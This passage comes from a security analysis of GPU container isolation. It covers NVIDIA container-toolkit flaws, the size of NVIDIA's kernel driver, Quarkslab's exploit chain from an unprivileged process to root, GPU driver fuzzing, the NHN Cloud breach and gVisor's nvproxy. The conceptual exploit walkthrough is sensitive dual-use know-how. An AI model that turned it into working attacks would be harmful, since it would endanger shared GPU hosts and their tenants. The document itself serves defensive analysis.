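On 1 July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-24260, another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in the toolkit. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives it a score of 8.5 and lists all toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 and all GPU Operator versions up to 26.3.1 as affected. An attacker could use the flaw to run code, gain privileges and tamper with data. NVIDIA described it in two sentences, without identifying the faulty component or saying whether CDI avoids the problem. The affected versions include some released after the switch to `os.Root`, so that change had not removed every flaw of this type.

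Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists version 1.19.1 as the fix and offers no satisfactory workaround for users who can't update. NVIDIA had released that version in May, but its list of changes mentions only matters such as start-up conditions and extra device files. Companies often delay publishing the details of a flaw so that users have time to update, but here users had little sign that the update was urgent. AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates the corrected Amazon Linux package to 20 July, nineteen days after the disclosure. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) listed no reported attacks as of 13 November.

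The toolkit was also a target at the 2026 Pwn2Own contest. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that on 14 May chompie, a researcher from IBM's X-Force team, exploited it with a single bug and won $50,000. Another team failed to get its attack working in the time allowed. The report gives no CVE identifier for the successful attack, so the attack may or may not have used the flaw NVIDIA disclosed in July.

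Weaker evidence of further trouble with CDI comes from the bug-bounty site huntr. Its listing *nvidia / nvidia-container-toolkit* shows unconfirmed reports from May 2026 that allege container escapes through CDI hooks. One describes a race condition in how a hook follows symbolic links, and huntr marks it as a duplicate of an earlier report. Another, which was still awaiting a decision, concerns a hook that changes file permissions. NVIDIA had stopped adding that hook by default in version 1.18.0, which would limit the flaw's effect even if the report proved correct.

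### Ordinary bugs or a faulty design?

These were arguably ordinary bugs. Races on file paths and careless handling of symbolic links and inherited environment variables have appeared in privileged Linux programs for decades. Wiz itself calls such flaws "old-school". The toolkit's code is public under the Apache 2.0 licence, so outsiders can inspect, correct or replace it. Google's separate GPU software shows that replacing it is practical, at least for a company with Google's resources.

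The number of known flaws is also an imperfect measure of quality. Researchers examined the toolkit much more closely after 2024, and Pwn2Own offered them money to break it. A less popular tool with the same weaknesses might have fewer known flaws because nobody had examined it.

NVIDIA's speed in fixing these flaws is harder to judge. ZeroPath praises its record of rapid patches and detailed advisories. NVIDIA fixed the 2024 flaw within four weeks of Wiz's report and published its bulletin on NVIDIAScape about two months after the contest. But the 2024 fix was incomplete, and a fix does not protect a host until someone installs it. Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260216175* (2026) records that the Linux distributor SUSE was still issuing an update for CVE-2024-0132 in February 2026, almost seventeen months after NVIDIA's first patch.

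The three flaws in the table involve two different coding mistakes, but each let an image's author influence a privileged program before the sandbox was complete. That common feature is stronger evidence against the design than the number of flaws. Correcting one mistake left attackers able to exploit the next, as the compatibility libraries show most clearly. NVIDIA patched the mounting code, withdrew the feature when the patch proved inadequate, and then restored it through a hook that was open to a different attack.

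But GPU access does not require the compatibility feature. A container needs device files and driver libraries, and a privileged program can supply both from a fixed list of the host's own files, without taking libraries from the image or accepting its environment variables. Amazon's workaround shows that the job can find the compatibility libraries itself. The main fault is therefore that the toolkit does optional set-up work with the host's privileges, when much of that work could be done inside the container. CDI partly addresses this by fixing the list of files in advance, but its privileged hooks still change the image's file tree.

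Operators can reduce the remaining risk from the toolkit by building all images in-house. But this does not protect the kernel driver, which a job can reach as soon as it is running.

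## What makes the GPU kernel driver easy to attack?

Any job with permission to use the GPU can attack NVIDIA's kernel driver, even without a crafted container image. The driver contains more than a million lines of privileged code and accepts complicated requests from any program that can open its device files. In October 2025, Quarkslab published an attack in which an ordinary program on a laptop used two flaws in the driver to read and write the kernel's memory.

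### A large driver within reach of every GPU job

By default, a Docker container can open only a few device files, such as `/dev/null` and `/dev/urandom`. The code behind them is small and belongs to Linux itself, so many people have tested it. Giving the container GPU access also lets it reach a far larger driver. *StepStone* (Zou, Pu and colleagues, 2026) puts NVIDIA's driver at 1.25 million lines of code, about five times the size of AMD's and fourteen times the size of the driver for Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones.

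A computing job cannot reach all of this code. Zou and colleagues roughly estimate that about 113,000 lines serve CUDA computing, while some 750,000 handle displays and general infrastructure. Of the driver's five modules, `nvidia-modeset.ko` and `nvidia-drm.ko` mainly serve graphics, and `nvidia-peermem.ko` lets network cards access GPU memory directly. *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon and Now I Can't Sleep*, a post by Edera, which sells container isolation, lists four device files that NVIDIA's toolkit puts into a container. These files lead to `nvidia.ko` and `nvidia-uvm.ko`, and the list does not include the display module's own file. A job can therefore attack less code than the full line count suggests, but the two modules it can reach do most of the driver's memory management, where Quarkslab found the flaws it reported.

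By default, NVIDIA's driver lets every user on the machine read and write its device files, according to a comment in its source code. A listing posted in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Device /dev/nvidia-caps not readable, generates errors in scripts* shows these permissions on a machine with three cards. Administrators can restrict access to users who need the GPU, but this doesn't protect against a hostile GPU job, which must be able to open the files to do any work.

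### Memory shared with the job

Most drivers receive requests only through system calls. GPU drivers also map some of the card's memory and registers into the job's process, because copying everything through the kernel would be slow. Jung, Jang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Moneta* that this gives an attacker more options. A hostile program can corrupt the shared buffers, send bad requests, or combine the two.

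The driver also has to keep an accurate record of the memory it shares. Zou and colleagues found a flaw in the function that maps device memory into a process. The driver could free its record of the allocated pages but keep a pointer to it, then use that pointer when the process asked for the mapping. An attacker who filled the freed space with other data might be able to choose which physical page the driver mapped, and so access any part of the host's memory. The researchers inferred this from the source code and did not build a working attack.

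Memory-safety bugs in the driver can also help an attacker who starts from the card. GPUBreach relied on such bugs in NVIDIA's driver for its last step, from the card to the host, according to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*.

### An interface for NVIDIA's own libraries

Linux developers try to keep ordinary system calls stable for many years because programs they have never seen depend on them. NVIDIA writes both the kernel driver and the libraries that call it, so it can change the interface by updating both together. Its installation instructions require the kernel modules and the rest of the driver to be the same version. Edera describes the interface as hundreds of undocumented commands that change between versions.

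CUDA's documentation covers more than 400 functions in its main library, but not the ioctls the library sends to the kernel driver. Outside reviewers therefore have no specification to check the driver against, and anyone who filters these ioctls has to keep up with NVIDIA's changes.

An interface meant for one set of libraries can also lead developers to make unsafe assumptions about how it will be used. NVIDIA's libraries create and combine objects in expected ways, so ordinary use mainly tests the driver on those patterns, while a hostile job can try any others.

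### What is open source and what is still closed

NVIDIA published the source code of its kernel modules in May 2022, with driver release R515, under a choice of the GPL and MIT licences. It still offers a proprietary version built from the same source. The installer now defaults to the open version, and Blackwell and later cards work only with that version. The open modules do not support cards older than Turing.

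Anyone can read the NVIDIA code that runs in the host's kernel on a current server, so Edera's post is out of date in calling all the kernel modules closed.

The user-mode driver remains closed-source in both versions. This matters little for the host's security, since a hostile job can bypass that driver. The closed-source GSP firmware is a bigger concern, because outsiders can't inspect its source code for flaws.

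Publishing the source code of the driver's kernel modules has helped both attackers and defenders. Attackers can use the header files to send commands directly. On the defensive side, Zou and colleagues compiled the modules with extra checks that report memory errors as they happen, which is much harder to do with a closed driver.

### A missing card and a leftover pointer

Quarkslab found the two flaws by manually testing how the driver allocates and manages memory. The first, CVE-2025-23300, involves a command that brings memory allocated through `nvidia.ko` into the unified memory system of `nvidia-uvm.ko`. The driver's record of an allocation normally includes a pointer to the card it belongs to, but one type of memory belongs to no card, so the pointer is null. When a process asked to map this type of memory, the driver used the null pointer without checking it, and the kernel thread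 crashed.

Linux often survives a crash like this, which its developers call an oops, by killing the process responsible. By itself, the flaw appears to let an attacker disrupt a machine but not take it over. *CVE-2025-23300* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives it a medium severity score of 5.5 and mentions only denial of service.

The second flaw, CVE-2025-23280, made the crash much more dangerous. The driver keeps a record of each operation in progress in a global tree, a data structure in which each record points to others, and removes the record when the operation ends. It stored these records on the kernel stack, the working memory that the kernel gives to each thread. If a thread crashed partway through an operation, the driver never removed its record. The kernel then freed the thread's stack, but the tree still pointed to it. This is a use-after-free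 flaw, in which a program keeps using memory that it no longer owns.

Quarkslab combined the flaws in an attack that went from an unprivileged process to full control of the kernel:

1. The process triggers the first flaw. The crash leaves a pointer to freed memory in the driver's tree.
2. The kernel reuses the freed addresses for a buffer that the attacker can write to. The attacker can now put a forged record where the old one was.
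3. The attacker opens the GPU's device file, which makes the driver add another record to the tree. As the driver rearranges the tree, it follows the forged pointers. This reveals some kernel addresses to the attacker and makes the driver write a pointer to a place the attacker has chosen.
4. The attacker uses that write to substitute a forged object for the kernel's record of an open file. Such a record tells the kernel which functions to call when a program uses the file, so the attacker can make the kernel call functions that copy memory.

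Linux places its kernel at a random address to make the last step harder. This system had only 512 possible addresses, and the attacker could test them one by one. Once the process could read and write kernel memory, it changed its own credentials to the administrator's.

Tenable's *CVE-2025-23280* (2025) lists a score of 7.0 for the second flaw and rates the attack as complex. That rating is fair, but the two scores are misleading when considered separately. An operator who put off fixing the "medium" flaw because it could only cause a crash would have left open the route to the more serious one.

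### The October 2025 fix

Quarkslab reported both flaws in June 2025. NVIDIA said in July that it could not reproduce them, and in August it asked Quarkslab to delay publication until mid-January 2026, when NVIDIA expected to have fixes. Quarkslab agreed to wait only until 23 October. NVIDIA released the fixes on 9 October, almost four months after the report, and Quarkslab published its account five days later.

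NVIDIA addressed the first flaw by adding a check that skips operations requiring a card when the memory has none. It addressed the second by adding a way to store the tree's records on the heap, a region of memory that survives the end of a thread. If a thread crashes in the repaired function, the tree no longer points to a freed stack.

Quarkslab noticed that NVIDIA seemed to use the safer method only in the function involved in this attack, while other functions still kept their records on the stack. A new bug that crashed one of them mid-operation might leave the same kind of pointer behind. Quarkslab did not test this, but the possibility gives operators a reason to take seriously even bugs that only crash the driver.

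### Would the attack work on a server?

Quarkslab demonstrated the attack on a ThinkPad P14s laptop with an NVIDIA T550 GPU, running Ubuntu 24.04 and version 570.86.15 of the open driver. A GPU container on a server with the same driver could probably trigger the first flaw, because the toolkit gives the container access to the modules involved, but the rest of the attack would be harder.

- **The webcam.** The attack used the laptop's webcam driver to obtain memory that both the kernel and the attacker could write to. A data-centre server normally has no webcam, and a container would not usually have access to one.
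- **A quiet machine.** Other activity at the wrong moment, especially new processes or calls to the NVIDIA driver, could spoil the attack. Quarkslab expected it to fail in most cases on a system under constant heavy load, which describes many GPU servers.
- **Damage to the driver.** The crashed thread still held several locks, so most later calls to the driver hung. On a shared server, other GPU jobs would soon stop working and someone would probably investigate. Quarkslab thought an attacker could release the locks after gaining control of the kernel, but did not try it.
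- **The response to a crash.** Administrators can set Linux to halt the whole machine after an oops. The attacker could then take the server down but would have no chance to use the leftover pointer.

These obstacles are specific to Quarkslab's method, which used the webcam as a convenient source of suitable memory. A determined attacker might find another source in a server's kernel.

In *CUDA de Grâce*, a conference talk, IBM researchers Palmiotti and Lovejoy (2025) described a race condition that made the driver free the same memory twice. According to a published summary of the talk, they used it to escape from a container in a live Azure AI environment and take over the host. The flaw is probably CVE-2025-23282, which CIRCL's *CVE-2025-23282 (GCVE-0-2025-23282)* (2025) describes as a race condition. NVIDIA's October *Security Bulletin* (2025) lists a race condition classified as a double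 free. The Azure attack is better evidence than the laptop demonstration that an untrusted container can threaten a data-centre host through the driver.

### Searching for flaws automatically

Much of what researchers know about GPU driver bugs comes from fuzzing, automated testing that feeds software many generated inputs and watches for errors. Continuous fuzzing has found thousands of bugs in the Linux kernel, but Zou and colleagues note that it has concentrated on common parts such as networking and file systems.

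Random commands rarely get far in a GPU driver because most commands must refer correctly to objects that earlier commands created. The driver also needs responses from a real card, so a laboratory can usually run only as many tests at once as it has cards.

Moneta, a system built by Jung and colleagues, gets around both problems. It runs a normal GPU program in a virtual machine with a real card and saves a complete copy of the machine's state. It then starts many copies without a card and begins fuzzing from the saved state, in which the driver has already created the objects it needs. With 128 copies running in parallel on one server, the researchers found ten unknown bugs, five in NVIDIA's driver, three in AMD's and two in the Mali driver. The manufacturers confirmed all ten.

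CUDA is well documented, so StepStone instead uses a large language model to turn the documentation of CUDA and other GPU libraries into instructions for syzkaller, a widely used kernel fuzzer. The fuzzer calls the libraries, which send the driver well-formed commands. In a 24-hour test, StepStone's instructions reached about four times as much of NVIDIA's driver code as those from earlier tools, including Moneta. The test left out Moneta's saved states, so it does not show that StepStone outperforms the complete Moneta system.

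In seven-day tests of NVIDIA, AMD and Mali drivers, StepStone found 11 new bugs, all in NVIDIA's. They included four use-after-free errors, one out-of-bounds read and three bugs that produced only warnings. These results do not show that AMD's driver is safer, because the NVIDIA tests ran on a server with eight GPUs and the AMD tests on a desktop with one. NVIDIA's driver also has much more code in which to find bugs.

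StepStone probably misses some of the flaws that matter most for sandboxing. NVIDIA's closed library may reject a strange value before it reaches the kernel, but a hostile job can bypass the library and send the value to the kernel directly. Zou and colleagues therefore recommend using StepStone alongside fuzzers that call the driver directly. The researchers spent about $1,200 on language models to describe four libraries and estimated that newer models would cut this to about $200, so the cost is unlikely to deter anyone, including attackers.

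### Moving the driver out of the kernel

Fuzzing can remove bugs from a driver, but it cannot show that none are left. Another approach is to give the driver fewer privileges, so that a bug does less damage. *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments* (Metzger, Markettos and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a driver for Arm's Mali GPUs, running most of the kernel driver as an ordinary process.

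The researchers kept some of the driver's code in the kernel. They put page-table management in a small, separate kernel component, which the operating system's maker would check, because a driver that controls the GPU's page tables can give the card access to any memory. If they had moved that code too, an attacker who took over the new process could still have used the card to attack the kernel. They also kept the most urgent responses to signals from the card in the kernel, inside restricted programs, to avoid delays.

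They built a second version using CHERI, an extension to processor hardware. On a CHERI processor, each pointer carries limits on the memory it can reach, and the hardware enforces them. This allows the driver and the programs that use it to share one address space without being able to read each other's memory freely, which makes switching between them faster. The researchers measured how much longer benchmarks took than with the same driver in the kernel:

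| Where the driver ran | Computing on the GPU | Graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 7.9% on average, 48.2% at worst | 5.5% on average, 12.6% at worst |
| CHERI compartment | 6% on average, 36.6% at worst | 5% on average, 11.2% at worst |

All the tests, including those with the driver in the kernel, ran on Morello, Arm's experimental CHERI computer. The figures therefore exclude the overhead of CHERI itself, which the researchers expect to be 2–3% on a production processor. Most of the protection comes from moving the driver out of the kernel, which would also work on conventional hardware, though without CHERI's defences against memory errors.

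The design protects the operating system's kernel from the GPU driver. It protects someone whose model is running on the same card less well, because one driver process serves several programs, and an attacker who controlled that process might still be able to interfere with the other programs' GPU work.

CHERI could also help if the driver stayed in the kernel. Metzger and colleagues expect it to stop use-after-free errors if the system also revokes old pointers, but not errors involving null pointers. In principle, Quarkslab's first flaw would still have crashed the driver, but the attacker could not have exploited the pointer it left behind.

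Applying the design to NVIDIA's driver would be a much bigger job because that driver is larger. The slowdown might also differ. In the Mali tests, it depended partly on how often a program submitted work to the GPU. CUDA programs might slow down less, since they submit most of their work without going through the kernel driver, but programs that rely on the driver to move memory between the CPU and GPU might slow down more.

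## How many driver flaws are found, and have attackers used them?

NVIDIA disclosed 98 flaws in its GPU drivers on 30 September 2026, compared with 14 or 15 in May and five in January. Until December, the best-documented attacks on these drivers were demonstrations by researchers. On 6 December, the South Korean provider NHN Cloud announced that intruders had used a flaw in an NVIDIA driver to break into its data centre in Gwangju, but it has not said which flaw.

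### NVIDIA's driver bulletins

NVIDIA usually collects driver flaws into a bulletin every few months and releases corrected drivers with it.

| Date | Driver flaws | Highest CVSS score | Relevance to Linux hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | At least 10 | 7.0 or higher | Partial: CVE-2025-23288, for example, affects only Windows |
| October 2025 | At least 6 | 7.0 or higher | Includes both flaws in Quarkslab's attack |
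| 28 January 2026 | 5 | 7.8 | CVE-2025-33219 is in the Linux kernel module |
| 19 May 2026 | 14 or 15 | 8.8 | The highest-scoring flaw, CVE-2026-24187, is in the Linux driver |
| 30 September 2026 | 98, plus 16 in vGPU software | Between 7.0 and 8.9 | At least five high-severity flaws are in the drivers for Linux and Windows |
| 7 December 2026 | At least 1 | 8.8 | CVE-2026-65152 lets a local user alter read-only memory |

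The 2025 figures are minimums. The July figure combines the partly overlapping lists in AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* and Dell's *DSA-2025-241* (2025). The October figure counts the two flaws from Quarkslab, three from Dell's *DSA-2025-353* (2025), and the double free that NVIDIA listed that month. NVIDIA had also fixed driver flaws earlier in 2025. Mishra, writing for the news site GBHackers, credits the researchers Xiaochen Zou and Wolfgang Frisch with reporting several of them.

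Earlier bulletins listed similar numbers of flaws. An older index of NVIDIA bulletins shows at least six in the October 2023 driver bulletin. The January 2026 bulletin had five, including one in the vGPU software that shares a card among virtual machines. eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* describes the Linux flaw, CVE-2025-33219, as an integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it and the stored value wraps round to a much smaller one. If a driver uses that value as a size, it may set aside too little memory and then write past the end.

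By contrast, NVIDIA rated 63 of September's driver flaws high and 35 medium. At the same time, it disclosed the 16 vGPU flaws, the worst of which was CVE-2026-47574.

### Two flaws that scored 8.8

CVE-2026-24187, from the May bulletin, is a use-after-free flaw, like the more serious of the two that Quarkslab exploited. An attacker could use it to run code, gain privileges, steal data or crash the system, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* names the Linux display driver and several components of NVIDIA's vGPU and cloud gaming software as affected. An advisory from the UAE Cyber Security Council lists five affected driver branches, from R535 to R595. R535 dates from 2023, so the flaw had probably been in the driver for years.

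NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-65152 on 7 December. The driver checks permissions incorrectly, so a local user can change memory shared with the host that should be read-only for that user. Host software may depend on that memory not changing, so a job that can write to it might influence more privileged code without sending it a request.

Both flaws require local access, which means that the attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. Under CVSS version 3.1, a local flaw can score at most 8.4 if the damage stays within the security boundary of the flawed component. A score of 8.8 therefore means that the person scoring the flaw judged that the damage can spread beyond that boundary. For someone relying on a sandbox, this is the most important thing to know about a driver flaw, but the published descriptions rarely explain it.

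The word "local" can also make a flaw sound less serious than it is. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, someone responsible for GPU servers on a financial customer's isolated network asked whether they had to install the May fix, since the flaw needs local access and the network has no outside connection. The question is reasonable if only trusted staff run programs there, but on a host that runs untrusted jobs, every job has local access as soon as it starts. Isolating the network doesn't change this, because people can still bring in hostile code inside a model, a library or a container image.

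Advice from OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, fits this better. It told administrators to first update GPU systems that are shared or that run outside software. It also warned that an update may require restarting GPU jobs or rebooting, which gives administrators a reason to delay when a machine is in the middle of a long training run.

### What the totals leave out

The number of flaws in a bulletin is a poor measure of the danger to any one machine. CVE-2025-23288 counts towards the July 2025 total, but GCVE (2025) describes it as a flaw in the Windows driver that can reveal system information, so a hostile job on a Linux server cannot use it. A bulletin's total can also miss the flaw that matters most for Linux GPU servers, CVE-2026-24187. Dell's *DSA-2026-169* (2026), which covers the company's client PCs, lists five other driver flaws from 2026 but not that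 one.

Some flaws are useful only to an attacker who already has a good deal of control. CVE-2026-24198, listed in the May bulletin, is a race condition in the Linux driver that only a privileged user can exploit, according to Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026). An attacker running an ordinary container job would first have to gain those privileges another way. Other flaws may be in graphics code that a computing job cannot reach, though NVIDIA's short descriptions often make this hard for outsiders to judge.

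Specialists can rate the same flaws very differently. TechRadar reported that most of the flaws in the May bulletin carried a "high" rating, while Cybersecurity Help rated all of them "low", presumably because none can be exploited over a network. The "low" rating may suit an office deciding which updates can wait, but it would mislead a company that rents out GPUs by the hour.

The totals are also a poor guide to how many flaws remain. As with the toolkit, they depend on how hard people look, and also on whether NVIDIA gives a separate identifier to every bug its engineers find. An attacker needs only one flaw that a job can reach, or two that work together, as in Quarkslab's attack, so a host with a dozen usable driver flaws is not much safer than one with fifty.

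### Did AI tools cause the September rise?

The September bulletin covered about seven times as many driver flaws as the May one. Most of the increase probably came from more searching, a change in what NVIDIA discloses, or a backlog released all at once, since the driver is unlikely to have become that much worse in four months.

AI tools may well explain the extra searching. Zou and colleagues had already used a language model to help find bugs in NVIDIA's driver. In *Wielki włam hakerów do państwowego centrum. Tak się kończy brak aktualizacji sterowników* (2026), the Polish technology site Spider's Web describes AI as an excellent tool for both defenders and criminals to find flaws in drivers and other software.

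This makes AI a plausible explanation for the rise but is not direct evidence of it. A company could produce a bulletin like September's by reviewing its own code with AI or by doing a large manual audit. To settle the question, NVIDIA would have to say who found each flaw, what tools they used, and whether it had also put more people on the work or changed its rules for assigning identifiers.

If AI-assisted searching explains the large total, the total is partly good news, because NVIDIA fixed the flaws it disclosed. But the driver would also have been less safe in earlier years than the much shorter lists suggested. Many of the flaws were probably already there, and anyone with similar tools could have found them first.

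### The breach at NHN Cloud

NHN Cloud, the cloud business of the South Korean internet company NHN, runs the National AI Data Center in Gwangju, which opened in October 2023 as part of a government programme for the AI industry. The centre serves about 200 institutions and commercial clients, and NHN Cloud added NVIDIA B300 GPUs there in August 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center*. The company has more than 7,200 customers across all its services, including the Bank of Korea.

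NHN Cloud dates the first intrusion attempt to about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. It confirmed the breach on 5 December and published a notice the next day. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026), which draws on two reports of that notice, states that a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver gave the attacker access to a container. It adds that investigators later found malicious code on some hypervisors, and that some customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with an outside system.

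NHN Cloud says it has no confirmation that personal information leaked, but that statement would not usually cover model weights, training data or source code. Faisal reports that NHN Cloud also said the content of services on the affected customer servers had been exposed. For a company training a model in Gwangju, that exposure is more worrying, although it does not establish that anyone copied a model.

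NHN Cloud blocked the attackers' addresses, isolated the machines they had used and revoked access rights that might have leaked. It also disabled the programming interface of a compromised management tool, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026). The company reported the breach to the Korea Internet & Security Agency and began notifying affected customers individually. Two days before the notice, it had reported an attack that flooded another of its regions with traffic, but it has not linked the two incidents.

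### What remains unknown about the breach

By 8 December NHN Cloud had not identified the flaw or the driver version. In *Удар по фундаменту ИИ. Через драйверы NVIDIA взломали национальный ИИ-центр Южной Кореи*, Antipov (2026) adds that the company was still working out exactly when the attackers compromised its systems. The 29 November time marks only the first recorded attempt.

Reports about the breach point to five high-severity flaws from NVIDIA's September bulletin, but Antipov and ThreatRoundup both note that nothing connects those flaws to the attack. Timing alone doesn't link CVE-2026-65152 to the attack either, although NVIDIA disclosed it the day after NHN Cloud's notice.

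Several news outlets have blamed old drivers for the NHN Cloud breach. CNews' *Национальный ЦОД целой страны взломали хакеры благодаря кривым драйверам Nvidia* (2026), citing The Register, says the company had apparently kept using insecure ones. Spider's Web blames laziness in its introduction but later acknowledges that the use of an outdated version is unconfirmed. NHN Cloud said it applied security patches after the breach, which would be consistent with attackers using a known flaw that already had a fix. It did not say which patches, so they may be unrelated to how the attackers got in.

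The biggest gap is between the container and the hypervisors. TMTPost's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞*, relaying a Chinese state television report, has the attackers using the driver flaw to enter the hypervisors themselves. KBY Technologies is more careful and notes that the company did not explain how the attackers moved from one to the other. At least three routes are possible:

- **Directly through the driver.** On many Linux hosts the hypervisor is part of the same kernel as the GPU driver. If the container ran on such a host, an attacker who took over the kernel through the driver would have controlled the hypervisor as well.
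- **Through a second flaw.** If the container ran inside a virtual machine with its own driver, the first flaw would have exposed only the guest's kernel. The attacker would have needed another way out of the virtual machine.
- **Through the management tool.** The attacker may have found credentials in the container or on its host, and used them to control the tool that NHN Cloud later disabled. Such a tool often has legitimate access to many hypervisors, so no further flaw would be necessary.

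NHN Cloud revoked access rights and disabled the tool's interface, which is consistent with the third route. But a company would probably take the same steps if the attackers had reached the tool only after taking over a hypervisor. If the attackers got from the driver straight to the hypervisor, other providers need to look at how they attach GPUs to customers' jobs. If the attackers reached the hypervisor through the management tool, stricter control of credentials might have contained the breach even with a vulnerable driver.

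### Earlier attacks

Attackers have used flaws in other manufacturers' GPU drivers. According to The Hacker News, Arm warned in June 2024 that attackers were already exploiting CVE-2024-4610, a use-after-free flaw in the kernel driver for its Mali GPUs. Mali GPUs are mostly in phones, so this case doesn't show how often attackers exploit such flaws on servers.

The NHN Cloud breach appears to be the first case in which a cloud provider has publicly blamed an NVIDIA driver flaw for a real intrusion. The team that escaped from a container in Azure had also attacked a live commercial service, but for research. The US agency CISA recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-23288 when it assessed the flaw in August 2025, but attackers were never likely to use a minor Windows flaw against a cloud.

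A short list of known attacks is weak evidence that few have happened. An intruder who controls the host's kernel can alter the logs that would reveal the break-in, and the victim may notice only its effects, such as stolen credentials or strange network traffic. Disclosure also depends on the law. South Korean companies must report a breach to the authorities within 24 hours of discovering it, according to Spider's Web, but a provider in a country without such a rule could repair its hosts without disclosing the attack.

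## How does gVisor's nvproxy let a sandboxed job use the GPU?

nvproxy is the part of gVisor that forwards a sandboxed job's GPU requests to the NVIDIA driver on the host. It accepts only types of request that it recognises, and the rest of gVisor still keeps the job away from the host's Linux kernel. But the host's driver carries out each request just as it would for an ordinary container, so a flaw in the code behind a permitted request remains within the job's reach.

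### One request, step by step

The sentry gives the job its own versions of NVIDIA's device files. When the job opens `/dev/nvidia-uvm`, the sentry has gVisor's file-handling process, the gofer, open the real file on the host. The job receives a file descriptor, the number a process uses to refer to an open file, from the sentry's table, and the sentry keeps the host's descriptor for its own use. Each file the job opens needs a separate open file on the host, according to gVisor's 2023 design proposal, because NVIDIA's driver uses open control files to tell jobs apart.

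gVisor's *uvm.go* (2023) contains the code that handles commands to `/dev/nvidia-uvm`. Some of these commands refer to another of the job's open files, such as the control file `/dev/nvidiactl`. Suppose the job knows its control file as number 5, while the sentry holds the matching host file as number 23. The command then goes through these steps:

1. The job makes an ioctl call, giving a command number and the address of a block of parameters. gVisor redirects the call to the sentry.
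2. The sentry looks up the command in a table for the host's driver version. If the table has no handler for it, the sentry logs a warning and returns an error, and the host's driver never receives the command.
3. The handler copies the parameters from the job's memory into the sentry's.
4. The handler looks up number 5 among the job's open files. It returns an error if there is no such file, or if the file is not one of the NVIDIA types it expects.
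5. The handler replaces 5 with 23 and makes the same ioctl call to the host's driver.
6. When the driver replies, the handler puts the 5 back and copies the parameters, now with the driver's results, into the job's memory.

Without the replacement, the driver would look for number 5 among the sentry's open files and find the wrong file or none. The copying should also improve security by preventing a job with several threads from changing a parameter while the driver is reading it, since the driver reads the sentry's copy.

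Some parameter blocks contain the addresses of other blocks. One example is the block for the command that carries NVIDIA's second layer of commands. gVisor's *frontend.go* (2023) defines this block, which holds the inner command's number, the address of its parameters, and their size. The address points to the job's memory, which the driver cannot use when the sentry makes the call, so nvproxy also copies the inner block and substitutes the address of its copy.

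nvproxy does little beyond this translation. It does not reproduce the driver's own logic, so it generally cannot tell whether a well-formed request would put the driver into a dangerous state.

### Memory that bypasses the proxy

Most of a job's data never goes through these steps, because the job maps memory on the card into its own address space and then reads and writes it directly. To set up the mapping, the job opens a new device file and sends a command on its existing control file. The driver attaches the details of the requested memory to the new file, which the job then maps. nvproxy forwards the command, and the sentry arranges the mapping.

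A job can also make its ordinary memory available to the card. The driver has to find the physical pages behind the job's addresses and pin them, which stops Linux from moving them while the card is using them. Copying the parameters is not enough, because the driver needs the job's actual pages. In the design proposal, the sentry maps those pages as one continuous range in its own address space and gives that range to the driver. It removes the mapping after the call but keeps the pages until the job frees the corresponding driver object, so nvproxy must track at least some of the driver's objects.

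When the job initialises unified memory, nvproxy has to add a flag so that the sentry and the job's process can share one open file. It removes the flag from the reply, unless the job had set it, so that the job doesn't see the change.

gVisor can run a job's code in several ways, which its developers call platforms. They first built nvproxy for platforms that run the job in ordinary Linux processes, where the host's kernel chooses the right caching rules for the card's memory. On the KVM platform, which uses the processor's virtualization features, the sentry has to set those rules itself. gVisor's current GPU guide lists KVM as supported too, but warns that CUDA's unified memory is unreliable there.

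### Why the driver version must match exactly

To make these substitutions, nvproxy needs the position of every address and file number in each parameter block. The command that creates driver objects accepts two layouts, one of 32 bytes and one of 48. After the first 24 bytes, the shorter layout has a size and a status code, while the longer one has an address. Software that parsed the shorter layout as the longer one would treat the size as part of an address.

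NVIDIA can change such layouts in any release. The design proposal quotes a statement from NVIDIA's discussion forum that the interface "does not have any ABI stability guarantees whatsoever". An ABI is the binary form in which two pieces of software exchange data. NVIDIA updates its libraries along with the kernel driver, but gVisor is released separately, so the same gVisor release may run on hosts with many different driver versions.

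When setting up GPU support, gVisor's *nvproxy.go* (2023) looks up the host's exact driver version in a table and returns an "unsupported Nvidia driver version" error if it is missing. According to the documentation for gVisor's *package nvproxy*, nvproxy has lists of the supported commands, object classes and data structures for each driver version, which can differ between versions, along with a checksum for NVIDIA's installer.

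An operator can override the check and make nvproxy use another version's layouts. This may work if NVIDIA has not changed any structure the job uses. If it has, nvproxy could translate the wrong field, or send the host's driver a file number that nvproxy should have replaced. gVisor's developers do not officially support the override and reject bug reports from anyone using it.

The developers also limit how many driver versions they maintain by supporting those available in Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's managed Kubernetes service, and dropping a driver when GKE does. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* sets a tighter limit, promising support for only the latest and the default NVIDIA driver in each GKE version.

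### Waiting for security updates

An operator can install NVIDIA's latest fix on the host immediately, but gVisor does not officially support running sandboxed GPU jobs on that driver version until it recognises it. Until then, the operator can keep the vulnerable driver, override the version check, or stop the jobs. Running the jobs without gVisor would also keep them going, but would remove the protection against Linux flaws. gVisor's guide advises users to update NVIDIA's driver promptly, yet the version check can prevent this. The problem would be most serious after a bulletin as long as the September 2026 one.

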